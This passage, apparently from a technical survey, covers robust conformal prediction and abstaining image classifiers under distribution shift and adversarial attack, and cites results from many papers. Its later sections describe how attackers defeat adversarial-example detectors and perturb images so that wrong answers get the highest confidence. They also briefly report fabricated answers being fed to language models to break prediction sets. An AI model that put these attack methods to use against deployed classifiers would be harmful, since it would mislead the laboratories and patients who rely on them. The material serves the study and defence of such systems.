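Yan and colleagues avoided this by treating the average over a fixed number of noisy copies as the score itself. Such a score is random, but if the software computes it the same way for every image, the calibration scores and the new unaltered score remain exchangeable. The proof then has to link the estimated average to the exact one only for the new image, once before the attack and once after it. Hoeffding's inequality says that each estimate is off by more than

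b = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

in the harmful direction with probability at most β, where N is the number of noisy copies. Calibrating to 1 − α + 2β pays for both possible failures.

With N = 256 and β = 0.001, the allowance for error, b, is large, at 0.116. In the worked case, adding b for the error before the attack raises the average from 0.80 to 0.916. The shift of 0.25 raises it to 0.948, and adding b again for the error after the attack raises it to 1.06. No score exceeds 1, so the set contains every label.

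In their experiments, the repaired method returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. To shrink the sets, they transformed the base score so that fewer scores fall just above the cutoff, so moving it adds fewer labels. This step needs another 500 labelled images. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, it reduced the average set on CIFAR-10 to 2.3 labels. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced that to 1.8 but took sixteen times the computation. On ImageNet, with ε = 0.25, the best version averaged 59 labels per set.

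### Bounding the network directly

A network verifier is a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over all inputs within a given distance of an image. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, used verifiers in place of noise, in two ways:

- At calibration, replace each calibration score with an upper limit on the scores within ε of that image, and compute the cutoff from these. An attacked image's score is no higher than the worst score near its original, and the worst scores of the original and calibration images are exchangeable.
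- At prediction, keep the ordinary cutoff but give each label the lowest score it could have within ε of the received image. The unaltered image is somewhere in that neighbourhood, so if its ordinary set contains the true label, the new set does too.

They aimed for 90% set coverage and attacked the test images with a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the network's prediction worse. Each cell gives the set coverage and the average number of labels:

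| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes, ε = 0.03) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes, ε = 0.02) | TinyImageNet (200 classes, ε = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Repaired smoothing | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| Repaired smoothing, transformed score | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| Verifier at prediction | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
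| Verifier at calibration | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

At these radii, the attack lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction by at most about two percentage points. The verifier methods restored the guarantee but made the prediction sets roughly two to three and a half times as large. Their coverage was well above 90%, so they allowed for more damage than the attack caused. Smoothing looks much worse here than in Yan and colleagues' own results, even though the radius here is smaller. One likely reason is that Yan and colleagues used networks trained on noisy images and Jeary and colleagues did not.

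Verification took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. When the verifier is used for calibration, it only has to run on the calibration images. Verifiers can also handle other distances, such as a limit on the change to each pixel value. For large networks, however, exact verification is infeasible, and the faster approximate methods give bounds too loose to be useful.

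In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does. They pass the output for each label through a sigmoid with temperature T, so the resulting score changes by at most ε/(4T) when the input changes by at most ε. With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, moving the cutoff by 0.05 is enough to account for this change. The calculation adds almost no computation to running the network.

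On ImageNet at ε = 0.02, their sets averaged 111 labels and took 0.012 seconds per image. A smoothing method with 1,024 noisy copies took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels. An average of 111 labels is still far from a single answer, and the engineer has to train a special network to get sets that small. Their method also works only for Euclidean distance.

Massena and colleagues found a second mistake in the 2022 paper by Gendler and colleagues. Its formula for the lowest coverage that ordinary sets could have under attack used the same calibration scores that had determined the cutoff, so the estimate can be too optimistic. The correction uses fresh labelled images, counts how many keep their true label in the set under every change up to ε, and inverts the binomial distribution to bound coverage. Dividing the failure probability by 2m − 2, where m is the number of fresh images,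 makes the upper and lower limits on coverage hold for all attack sizes at once. With this audit, a laboratory could keep its small ordinary sets and still know how much coverage an attack could remove.

### One noisy copy

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, removed the averaging altogether. Their method adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy images. For a particular image, let β be the probability, over its noise, that the set contains the true label. After an attack of size ε, that probability is at least

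Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − ε/σ)

β varies from image to image, but this function is convex, so the average coverage under attack is at least the value of the function at the average β. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.5, a 90% guarantee on unaltered images becomes Φ(1.28 − 0.25), or 84.9%, on attacked ones. To guarantee 90% under attack, the engineer calibrates to Φ(1.28 + 0.25), or 93.7%. There is no estimated average in this argument, so it needs no allowance for estimation error.

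These are the average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with a 90% guarantee under attack:

| ε | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 |

Light noise gives smaller sets than heavy noise at small radii, but larger sets at large radii. The jump to ten labels is partly because the calibration set is too small. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.75, the method has to calibrate to 99.7%, which takes roughly 370 images, but each run used about 205.

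Using one noisy copy per image instead of 128 cut the time for 1,000 ImageNet pictures from 71 minutes to 33 seconds, in a pipeline that removes noise with one large network and classifies with another. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that the best competing method needed roughly 64 to 128 copies to match their set sizes.

The guarantee is weaker in one respect because it averages over the noise. An attacker who knows the exact noise in advance can break it, so the software must draw new noise that the attacker cannot predict. The sets also vary more, so the same slide could get one label on one run and three on the next.

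### From a robust set to an answer

An abstaining classifier built on these methods could answer when the prediction set has one label, as with ordinary conformal prediction. It would rarely answer on a task with many classes. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet results for a standard network, the sets at ε = 0.06 averaged 14 labels, and only 14% contained one label or none.

As with ordinary prediction sets, the misses can be concentrated among the single-label answers. If 14% of attacked images also get one label and the sets miss the true label for 10% of all images, about 70% of the answers could be wrong. The actual error rate is probably much lower, since Zargarbashi and colleagues found that their small sets also met the coverage target. But guaranteeing a selective risk of 5% at that acceptance rate would require a miss rate of about 0.7% across all images. Calibrating for that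 would enlarge the sets and reduce the acceptance rate further.

These guarantees also do not limit the size of a set under attack. An attacker can add a second plausible label to a one-label set, which preserves coverage but still sends the slide to a pathologist.

### Certified low confidence around unfamiliar images

Prediction sets don't help when an image has no correct label. In that case the attacker wants to raise the classifier's confidence above the threshold, so the useful certificate is an upper limit on confidence throughout the image's neighbourhood.

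Interval bound propagation is a simple way to compute one. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε, each value lies in a known interval, and the software works out the resulting interval for every unit, layer by layer. Suppose that a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, this gives a largest possible lead u_kl of class k's logit over class l's, and therefore

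confidence in class k ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−u_kl)), summing over the other classes l

If there are ten classes and no class can lead another by more than 1, confidence cannot exceed 23% for any altered version of that image in the neighbourhood. A system with a 90% threshold would abstain on all of them.

The intervals are computed as if every unit could reach its extreme at the same time, so they widen with each layer. For a network with ordinary training, the resulting limit is typically 100% and therefore useless. Engineers can compute the limit on a large collection of outlier images and add it to the training objective, so that the network learns to keep it low. ACET, which trains only against alterations found by a search, still has a certified limit of 100%.

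This works better when the unfamiliar images look less like the familiar ones. A network trained this way on house numbers had an average confidence of 91.5% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100 photographs, its certified limit averaged 16.7% for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, so a threshold can easily separate the two. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 had an average limit of 46% on CIFAR-100 photographs, even for changes of at most 0.01. Its average confidence on CIFAR-10 was only 49.6%, compared with 95.1% after ordinary training, so a threshold that rejects most of the attacked photographs would also reject many familiar images.

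Each certificate covers the neighbourhood of one image. Engineers can compute the limits for a test set of unfamiliar images, but this doesn't guarantee a low limit around a new kind of image that arrives after deployment.

### Choosing a distance and a radius

All these certificates require a distance measure and a radius chosen in advance, and attackers don't have to keep to either. If a new scanner shifts every pixel value by 0.05, a CIFAR-10-sized image moves by a Euclidean distance of 2.8, more than 20 times the 0.125 in the worked case. Larger images move further. Rotating a slide slightly can change its pixel values even more, although the diagnosis stays the same.

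Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, examined a defence that takes less computation, which is to attack the calibration images and calibrate on the results. If the attacker later uses the same method at the same strength, the attacked images are exchangeable with the attacked calibration images and set coverage is 90%. A stronger attack lowers coverage, and a weaker one makes the sets needlessly large. Qian and Xing note that hitting the target exactly requires knowing the attack's strength, so they aim for a band, such as 88% to 92%, over a range of strengths. They used a simple one-step attack, and calibrating on it gives no guarantee against a better one.

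They also tested Gendler and colleagues' smoothing method on CIFAR-100 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and the method failed to maintain coverage. Changes of this size can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 1.7, well beyond the radii at which smoothing gave informative sets on CIFAR-10.

The guarantees for prediction sets also require the images to be exchangeable with the calibration images before the attacker alters them. In the earlier example of a laboratory that takes on a specialist clinic, set coverage fell from 90% to 70% without an attack. Moving the cutoff by ε/σ would then guarantee only that an attack could not push coverage below 70%. An attacker who can choose which slides to submit could cause the same loss without altering any images, by sending mostly hard ones.

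## Experiments on shifted and unfamiliar images

A new scanner or a new group of patients usually changes images by far more than the certificates for small perturbations allow. To test abstention in such cases, researchers train a classifier on one collection of images and check whether the images it gets wrong in another collection still receive the lowest scores.

### How much shift damages the ranking

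Rabanser and Papernot measured how far selective classifiers fall short of a perfect ordering. At each acceptance rate, they subtracted the classifier's accuracy on the accepted images from the accuracy that a perfect ordering would give. The selective classification gap is the average of this difference over all acceptance rates.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) reports a test of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10C, with softmax confidence as the score. CIFAR-10C consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The gap rose from 0.4 percentage points on undamaged images to 10.6 at the highest severity. It also widened on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides for training cancer detectors, when the test slides came from a different hospital.

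Part of that rise reflects lower accuracy, because a classifier that makes more mistakes has more of them to rank, but the ranking itself also got worse. For a classifier with accuracy a, a perfect ordering has an average accuracy of a − a·ln a over all acceptance rates, while a random ordering has accuracy a at every rate. The gap for a random ordering is −a·ln a, which is about 5 points at 95% accuracy and 35 points at 50%. Dividing the measured gap by this number gives a normalised gap, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. The random gap never exceeds 37 points, so the normalised gap on the worst images was at least 0.29. On undamaged images it would be about 0.08 at 95% accuracy, which is typical for this network.

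Rabanser and Papernot also bound the gap by a sum of terms for images that nobody could label with certainty, the classifier's own mistakes, bad ranking, chance, and shift. The bound is false as written. Suppose every image has a 20% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always answers "class 1". At an acceptance rate of 20%, a perfect ordering would make no errors, but the classifier is right only 20% of the time, so the gap is 80 points. The terms add up to only 20 points because the formula for the classifier's mistakes gives zero here. Defining that term as the accuracy lost relative to the best possible answer repairs the bound. The measured gaps do not depend on the bound.

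### Why better calibrated confidence barely changes the ranking

Engineers also call confidence values "calibrated" when, for example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The usual method is temperature scaling, which can make an overconfident network's confidence values accurately reflect its average error rate. But a system that answers the 80% of images with the highest confidence uses only the images' ranking by confidence, and temperature scaling mostly preserves that ranking.

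If T is the temperature and g_j is the lead of the largest logit over the logit of class j, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_j / T)), summing over the other classes j

With two classes there is only one lead, and a larger lead always means higher confidence, so changing T cannot reorder the images. With three or more classes it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two images:

| Image | Leads over the other two classes | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
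|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 57.6% | 41.1% |
| B | 0.1 and 3 | 51.2% | 42.8% |

Two given images change places only at isolated temperatures, but raising T from 1 to 3 reorders every pair that changes places once between those values. The number of such pairs has to be measured, so their claim that these swaps require finely tuned logits and affect a vanishingly small share of images is too strong.

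Rabanser's measurements on CIFAR-100 support the practical conclusion. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and the selective classification gap, both in percentage points:

| Score | Small network: calibration error | Small network: gap | ResNet-18: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 14.2 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
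| With temperature scaling | 0.8 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but barely narrowed the gap. The ensemble narrowed the gap because averaging five networks changes the order of the images.

Another of their experiments suggests that the classifier's internal features could provide a better order. They trained a second, small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from these features. It did barely better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, but much better on CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs. The features therefore contained information about errors that the softmax score had lost. These images came from the training distribution, so the experiment does not show that the features would still predict errors after a shift.

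### Conformal sets at new clinics

A conformal guarantee concerns a fixed cutoff, so a shift can break it even if the ranking stays good. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested this on Camelyon17 in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. They trained five ResNet-34 networks to tell tumour from normal tissue in small square patches of slides from three clinics. On other patches from those clinics, the networks were right 97.6% of the time. They then calibrated prediction sets ten times for each network, using 1,000 patches each time and coverage targets from about 97.6% to 100%.

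The sets met their coverage targets on new patches from the same three clinics, but coverage fell below the target at two other clinics. Coverage also missed the target when Mehrtens and colleagues kept the original clinics but resampled the patches to change the proportion of tumour.

Their experiment on photographs of seven skin conditions shows how a change in class frequencies can lower coverage. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. Overall coverage would therefore fall at a clinic that sees fewer moles, as with the easy and hard slides in the earlier example.

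Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled patches from the new clinics restored coverage there. Labelling that many patches takes little work, because a pathologist who outlines the tumour on a slide labels thousands at once. But recalibration would be harder in practice than in this experiment. Camelyon17 has only 50 slides with outlined tumours, from five clinics, so the patches for recalibration and testing must have come from the same 20 or so slides. Drawing both sets at random from one pool guarantees that they are exchangeable. A laboratory would instead recalibrate on this month's slides and use the result on next month's, which come from different patients. A thousand patches from 20 slides provide much less information about new patients than the same number taken from a thousand patients.

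Labeling a skin photograph requires a diagnosis. Each new clinic would need its own calibration images, and guaranteeing coverage for each of seven conditions would require a separate set for each condition. At 1,000 images per set, a clinic would need 7,000 diagnoses, and some conditions are too rare to supply 1,000 images. Reweighting the old images can reduce this work if the clinic knows how its mix of diagnoses has changed. Mehrtens and colleagues also ask whether a laboratory with that many new labels should use them to improve the classifier instead.

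Restoring coverage may still help an abstaining system little. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most of the prediction sets at high coverage targets contained conditions from both groups, so they could not guide treatment.

### Scores designed for shifted images

A better confidence score could reduce errors under shift without new labels from each clinic. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For selective classification, it implies that the best score is a likelihood ratio:

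score(x) = (how common images like x are among right predictions) / (how common they are among wrong predictions)

A threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong predictions of any rule that rejects the same share of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prediction is right equal this ratio times a constant. The ratio therefore ranks images in the same order as the true probability that the prediction is right, which Chow's rule also uses. Heng and Soh contribute a new way to estimate that order.

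Heng and Soh's method runs the classifier on labelled training images and sorts their features into two groups, one for images it got right and one for images it got wrong. One version finds the 25 nearest neighbours of a new image in each group. The score is the average logarithm of the distances to the wrong group minus the same average for the right group. If the neighbours in the wrong group are all twice as far away as those in the right group, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. Another version fits normal distributions to the features and compares distances from their centres. Heng and Soh get their best results by adding a multiple of the logit lead, the difference between the largest and second-largest logits.

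They tested three networks. CLIP is a vision-language model trained to match images with captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. EVA is a very large image network trained on ImageNet labels, and ResNet-50 is a much smaller one. The table shows the normalised gap, averaged over ordinary ImageNet photographs and three shifted collections with the same 1,000 classes: newly gathered photographs, sketches, and heavily corrupted images.

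| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.479 | 0.264 | 0.226 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.567 | 0.282 | 0.940 |
| Logit lead | 0.239 | 0.172 | 0.207 |
| Likelihood ratio, nearest neighbours | 0.235 | 0.188 | 0.521 |
| Likelihood ratio, normal distributions | 0.263 | 0.180 | 0.380 |
| Nearest neighbours plus logit lead | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.202 |
| Normal distributions plus logit lead | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.195 |

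The combined scores are best on average for every network, but the logit lead alone accounts for most of the improvement over softmax confidence. For ResNet-50, the likelihood ratio without the logit lead is much worse than softmax confidence. This is probably because ResNet-50 was trained on the same images that supply the two groups, so its mistakes on them are a poor guide to its mistakes on new images. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet labels, so its mistakes on those images are more representative. On the sketches, however, ResNet-50's softmax confidence beats every other score.

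The theory does not guarantee good results under shift. The optimal ratio depends on the right and wrong predictions that occur in deployment, but Heng and Soh estimate it from ordinary training images. If a new scanner leads to a kind of error that never occurred on the training images, the group of wrong predictions used for the estimate contains no example of it.

For CLIP, the method also needs many labelled images, about 1.3 million if it uses the full ImageNet training set. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the nearest-neighbour combination had a normalised gap of 0.187 with all of these labels, 0.229 with 1% of them and 0.245 with 0.1%, or about one image per class. The logit lead alone, which needs no labels, had a gap of 0.246.

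The CLIP results also qualify the claim that temperature scaling cannot help. As T shrinks towards zero, the smallest lead dominates the formula for confidence, so ranking by softmax confidence becomes ranking by the logit lead. Lowering the temperature could halve CLIP's normalised gap, from 0.479 to nearly 0.239, whereas the same change reduces ResNet-50's gap only from 0.226 to 0.207. Heng and Soh computed CLIP's logits as dot products between image and text features, which typically differ by so little that the softmax probabilities over 1,000 classes are almost equal. Temperature scaling usually changes T much less than this, which is consistent with the small effects that Rabanser and Papernot found.

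### Rejecting hard and unfamiliar images together

Deployed classifiers need to reject familiar images that they would mislabel, as well as images that none of their labels fit. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, argue that a detector of unfamiliar images is the wrong tool for this, because even a perfect one accepts every familiar image that the classifier mislabels, and an imperfect one also rejects some that the classifier labels correctly.

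Suppose that 1,000 images consist of 800 familiar ones that the classifier labels correctly, 100 familiar ones that it mislabels and 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images still accepts the 100 mislabelled familiar ones. A score that perfectly identifies mistakes on familiar images but cannot recognise unfamiliar ones accepts the 100 unfamiliar images, which all count as errors. In both cases, 100 of the 900 accepted images are wrong, giving a selective risk of 11%.

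The ideal score combines two probabilities. Let u be the probability that none of the labels fits the image, and p the probability that the classifier's label is right if one of them does fit. Then

probability that the answer is right = (1 − u) × p

Softmax confidence estimates p and contains only indirect information about u. Distance from the training images mainly reflects u, and it can give a poor score to a clear sketch of a cat that the classifier labels correctly.

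The best way to combine the two scores also depends on the proportion of images that are unfamiliar. Take an ambiguous but familiar image with p = 0.6 and u = 0, and a strange-looking one with p = 0.95. If 10% of images are unfamiliar and the strange image has u = 0.5, its answer is right with probability 0.475. This is lower than the ambiguous image's 0.6, so the system should reject the strange image first. If only 1% are unfamiliar, Bayes' rule lowers u for the same image to about 0.08. Its answer is now right with probability 0.87, so the system should reject the ambiguous image first. A rule with a fixed balance between the two scores cannot be best in both settings, and the calibration set cannot be used to tell which setting will apply.

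SIRC, an existing rule of this kind, multiplies one minus the softmax confidence by a factor that grows when the network's features are unusually weak. The factor is about 1.05 for a typical image and about 8.4 for an image whose features are five standard deviations weaker than average. An image with features that weak and 95% confidence therefore ranks level with a typical image at 60%.

In Heng and Soh's tests, SIRC did worse than softmax confidence alone for all three networks on the shifted ImageNet collections. It also did worse for CLIP and EVA when the test data included images from unknown classes, the task it was designed for. With CLIP, its ranking on that task was slightly worse than random. Weak features may not indicate unfamiliar images in these networks. Heng and Soh set SIRC's constants by its original recipe, so a version adapted to each network might do better.

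Liang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of combined scores evaluated the two tasks separately. A score can then look good on both without anyone measuring the error rate among the answers that a mixed stream of images would receive. They propose a single risk–acceptance curve that counts every kind of error. Heng and Soh's results for EVA can be read this way. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates, for the four collections with known classes and for ImageNet photographs mixed with images from unknown classes:

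| Score | Known classes, including shifted images | Unknown classes mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Logit lead | 4.1% | 6.8% |
| Likelihood ratio, normal distributions | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Normal distributions plus logit lead | 3.9% | 5.7% |

Distance is slightly worse than softmax confidence when all the classes are known, but clearly better when some are unknown. The likelihood ratio does well in both cases. Adding the logit lead to the likelihood ratio helps only when all the classes are known.

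### Whether larger models narrow the gap

With the best score for each network, the average selective risk on the collections with known classes was 15.8% for ResNet-50, and 6.4% and 3.9% for the larger CLIP and EVA models. The normalised gaps were closer together, at 0.195, 0.187 and 0.157, so most of the improvement came from higher accuracy rather than from better separation of correct and incorrect predictions. Plain softmax confidence ranked CLIP's predictions much worse than ResNet-50's.

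Vision-language models can also state their confidence in words or numbers. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested whether that confidence falls when the model sees less. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first saw 15 to 18 frames from each video and gave each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. It then answered the same questions using six frames.

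| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Acceptance rate at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence, since it fell by only about 3% when the number of frames fell by two-thirds. Another measure of confidence, based on the model's probabilities for the five answer letters, averaged 0.87 with all the frames and 0.88 with six.

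This comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Confidence should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames. Six frames are often enough to answer a question, and accuracy fell by only about four percentage points. At the fixed threshold, the system accepted fewer answers and its selective risk stayed the same, which is what an abstaining system should do. In Ortiz's example of overconfidence, the model answered a question about two dogs correctly with 18 frames and incorrectly with six. Its confidence in the wrong answer was 0.70, so the threshold of 0.71 would have rejected it. The sample is also small. The 9.3% is 15 errors in 161 answers, which is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 15%.

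When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average confidence from the answer letters fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. This is better evidence of a problem, though Ortiz did not report selective risk at a fixed threshold for this case, and newer models may respond differently.

### What benchmarks cannot show

Researchers choose the shifts in these benchmarks before the test. CIFAR-10C contains only the 15 kinds of damage its designers thought to include, and Camelyon17 can show how a classifier performs at two new clinics but not how much its results vary across hundreds. A score that works on blur and fog may fail on a staining fault that nobody included. Researchers also choose the proportion of shifted images. Heng and Soh mixed each shifted collection with ordinary ImageNet photographs, which can make ranking easier. A score that only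 recognises badly corrupted images will move many errors to the bottom of the list, even if it cannot separate correct from incorrect predictions among the corrupted images.

Researchers can also tune scores, deliberately or not, to the benchmarks they report. Heng and Soh described each class to CLIP as "a real, high-quality, clear and clean photo" of the object, and kept this wording because it slightly improved the scores. The wording suits a benchmark in which the shifted images are sketches and corrupted photographs, but would probably help less if they were equally clear photographs from a different country. Their combined score also needs a weight for the logit lead. In the nearest-neighbour version, this weight was 10 for CLIP and 0.5 for EVA. They recommend choosing it so that both parts of the score have similar sizes, and the results on ImageNet were not very sensitive to it. But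 an engineer has no labelled images from a future shift to check the choice against.

Most of these comparisons also leave out the threshold. A risk–acceptance curve shows how well a score could do on the shifted images if someone chose the threshold after seeing them, but a deployed system keeps the threshold it had before the shift. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the system accepts more images and its selective risk usually rises, even though the curve does not change.

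## Experiments on attacks against the abstention decision

Attacks are designed to exploit a particular classifier, unlike the corruptions in benchmarks such as CIFAR-10C. The harm an attacker can do depends on what they control. Someone who submits slides to a laboratory can alter the images. A supplier of training data or of a finished network can tamper with the system before the laboratory installs it. The system's owner controls all of it and may want it to abstain on certain people. An attacker may want the system to accept wrong answers or to reject right ones.

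### Evading a detector

An ordinary adversarial perturbation alters an image just enough to change the label the classifier assigns, so the classifier often gives the altered image low confidence. Detecting altered images and abstaining on them therefore seemed a possible defence, even for a classifier that could not label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all.

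Carlini and Wagner first tested ten detectors against an attacker who did not know that a detector was present. Under a stronger standard attack, six were much less effective than researchers had believed. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector and searched for altered images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. Five detectors now gave no protection, three slightly increased how much the attacker had to change an image, and two helped only on simple images.

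One of the ten defenses added an extra class for altered images and trained the network on examples of them. It caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset when the attacker did not know about the defense, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean size of the changes to the images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Attacks also worked without access to the network. Carlini and Wagner trained two defended networks on separate halves of the training data, and 98% of the attacks on one also worked on the other, although the changes had to be more than twice as large.

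Another detector succeeded because of a quirk of the MNIST dataset. The border of a genuine digit is almost always black, while altered digits tend to have slightly brighter borders. The detector picked up this difference and was useless on colour photographs.

The hardest detector to defeat used Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs per image and rejected an image if the predictions varied too much. It caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 images from attackers unaware of the detector, and still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it. They traced this to a flaw in their own search and changed the method. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* that the attack eventually succeeded 98% of the time on CIFAR-10, with notably large changes to the images. A detector may survive an attack only because the attack was badly designed,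 which is partly why Tramèr distrusted detectors whose results implied record-breaking classifiers.

### Giving wrong answers the highest scores

An attacker can alter a selective classifier's confidence scores without changing any of its predicted labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) built such an attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. It alters each image slightly to lower the classifier's confidence if the predicted label is right and raise it if the label is wrong. If a change would alter the label, the attack tries a smaller one. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack.

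Disrupting the ranking of predictions by confidence takes smaller changes than flipping labels does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-class classifier labels one slide correctly with 62% confidence and mislabels another with 58% confidence. An attacker must push the first slide's confidence below 50% to flip its label, but can rank the mislabeled slide above it by moving each score a little over two percentage points. Changes too small to flip a label are useless to an attacker who only wants to flip labels, but they still worsen the ranking whenever they move a correct prediction below an incorrect one.

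Galil and El-Yaniv measured the attack's effect by the area under the risk–acceptance curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates. For a ResNet-50 with 76.01% accuracy on ImageNet, the attack raised this average from 7.0% to 45.7% (reported as 69.9 and 456.6, because the paper multiplies the area by 1,000). Accepting images at random would have given a lower risk of 24.0% at this accuracy, and the worst possible ordering would have given 58.2%.

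In that test, the attacker could see only the labels that the ResNet-50 returned, and computed the changes using ten substitute networks. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack used 0.021 on average. The substitutes were also ResNet-50s, which probably helped. Against four other architectures, the same attack raised the average selective risk to 30–36%. A limit of 0.0005 was enough to double the ResNet-50's average selective risk. But an ordinary image file stores only 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so such a change would disappear when the attacker saved the image.

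An attacker with full access to the network did more damage with smaller changes to the image. Changes of at most 0.005, just over one brightness level, raised the ResNet-50's average selective risk to 55.5%, close to the worst possible.

SelectiveNet's trained rejection head gave little protection. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 77.8% of the test images with a selective risk of 0.67%. An attacker with full access to the model and a perturbation limit of 0.005 raised this risk to 8.29%, just below the 8.30% that would result from accepting every misclassified image. The classifier mislabelled 646 test images (6.46%), and the attack raised the number of these it accepted from about 52 to nearly all of them. Attacking the softmax confidence increased the selective risk more than attacking the rejection head itself, which raised it to 7.72%.

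Like most of the benchmark comparisons, these measurements do not use a fixed threshold. With a fixed threshold, the attack would also cause many correct answers to be rejected, and a laboratory could notice without any labels that its acceptance rate had fallen. An attacker could avoid this by altering only the images that the classifier gets wrong. If all of SelectiveNet's rejected errors moved above the threshold and nothing else changed, the acceptance rate would rise from 78% to 84% and the selective risk would rise to 7.7%.

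Ensembles were more resilient. The table gives the average selective risk under attack by someone with full access:

| Largest change per pixel value | One ResNet-50 | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.00005 | 8.6% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.0005 | 26.9% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| 0.005 | 55.5% | 52.3% | 51.1% |

The ensembles have a large advantage at a limit of 0.0005 but almost none at 0.005, the only one of these limits that allows changes an ordinary image file can record.

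The attacker needs to know which of the classifier's answers are wrong, though another accurate model can supply a good guess. Some attackers care about only one label and don't need this information. For example, someone who wants a lender to make bad loans could raise the confidence of every "approve", right or wrong. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) gave language models fabricated wrong answers attributed to other models. Attackers who did not know the right answers cut prediction set coverage by 36 to 40 percentage points on the 10% of questions they chose to attack.

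### Making every answer look certain

Ledda and colleagues distinguish overconfidence attacks, which make the classifier more certain, from underconfidence attacks, which make it less certain. Neither attack requires knowing which answers are right. In the earlier example of 1,000 slides, the classifier accepted half the slides at a threshold of 0.9, with a selective risk of 1%. An overconfidence attack that pushed every slide's confidence above the threshold would raise the risk to 10%, the classifier's overall error rate. It would also raise the acceptance rate to 100%, which any laboratory would notice, so an attacker would more plausibly alter only a few slides.

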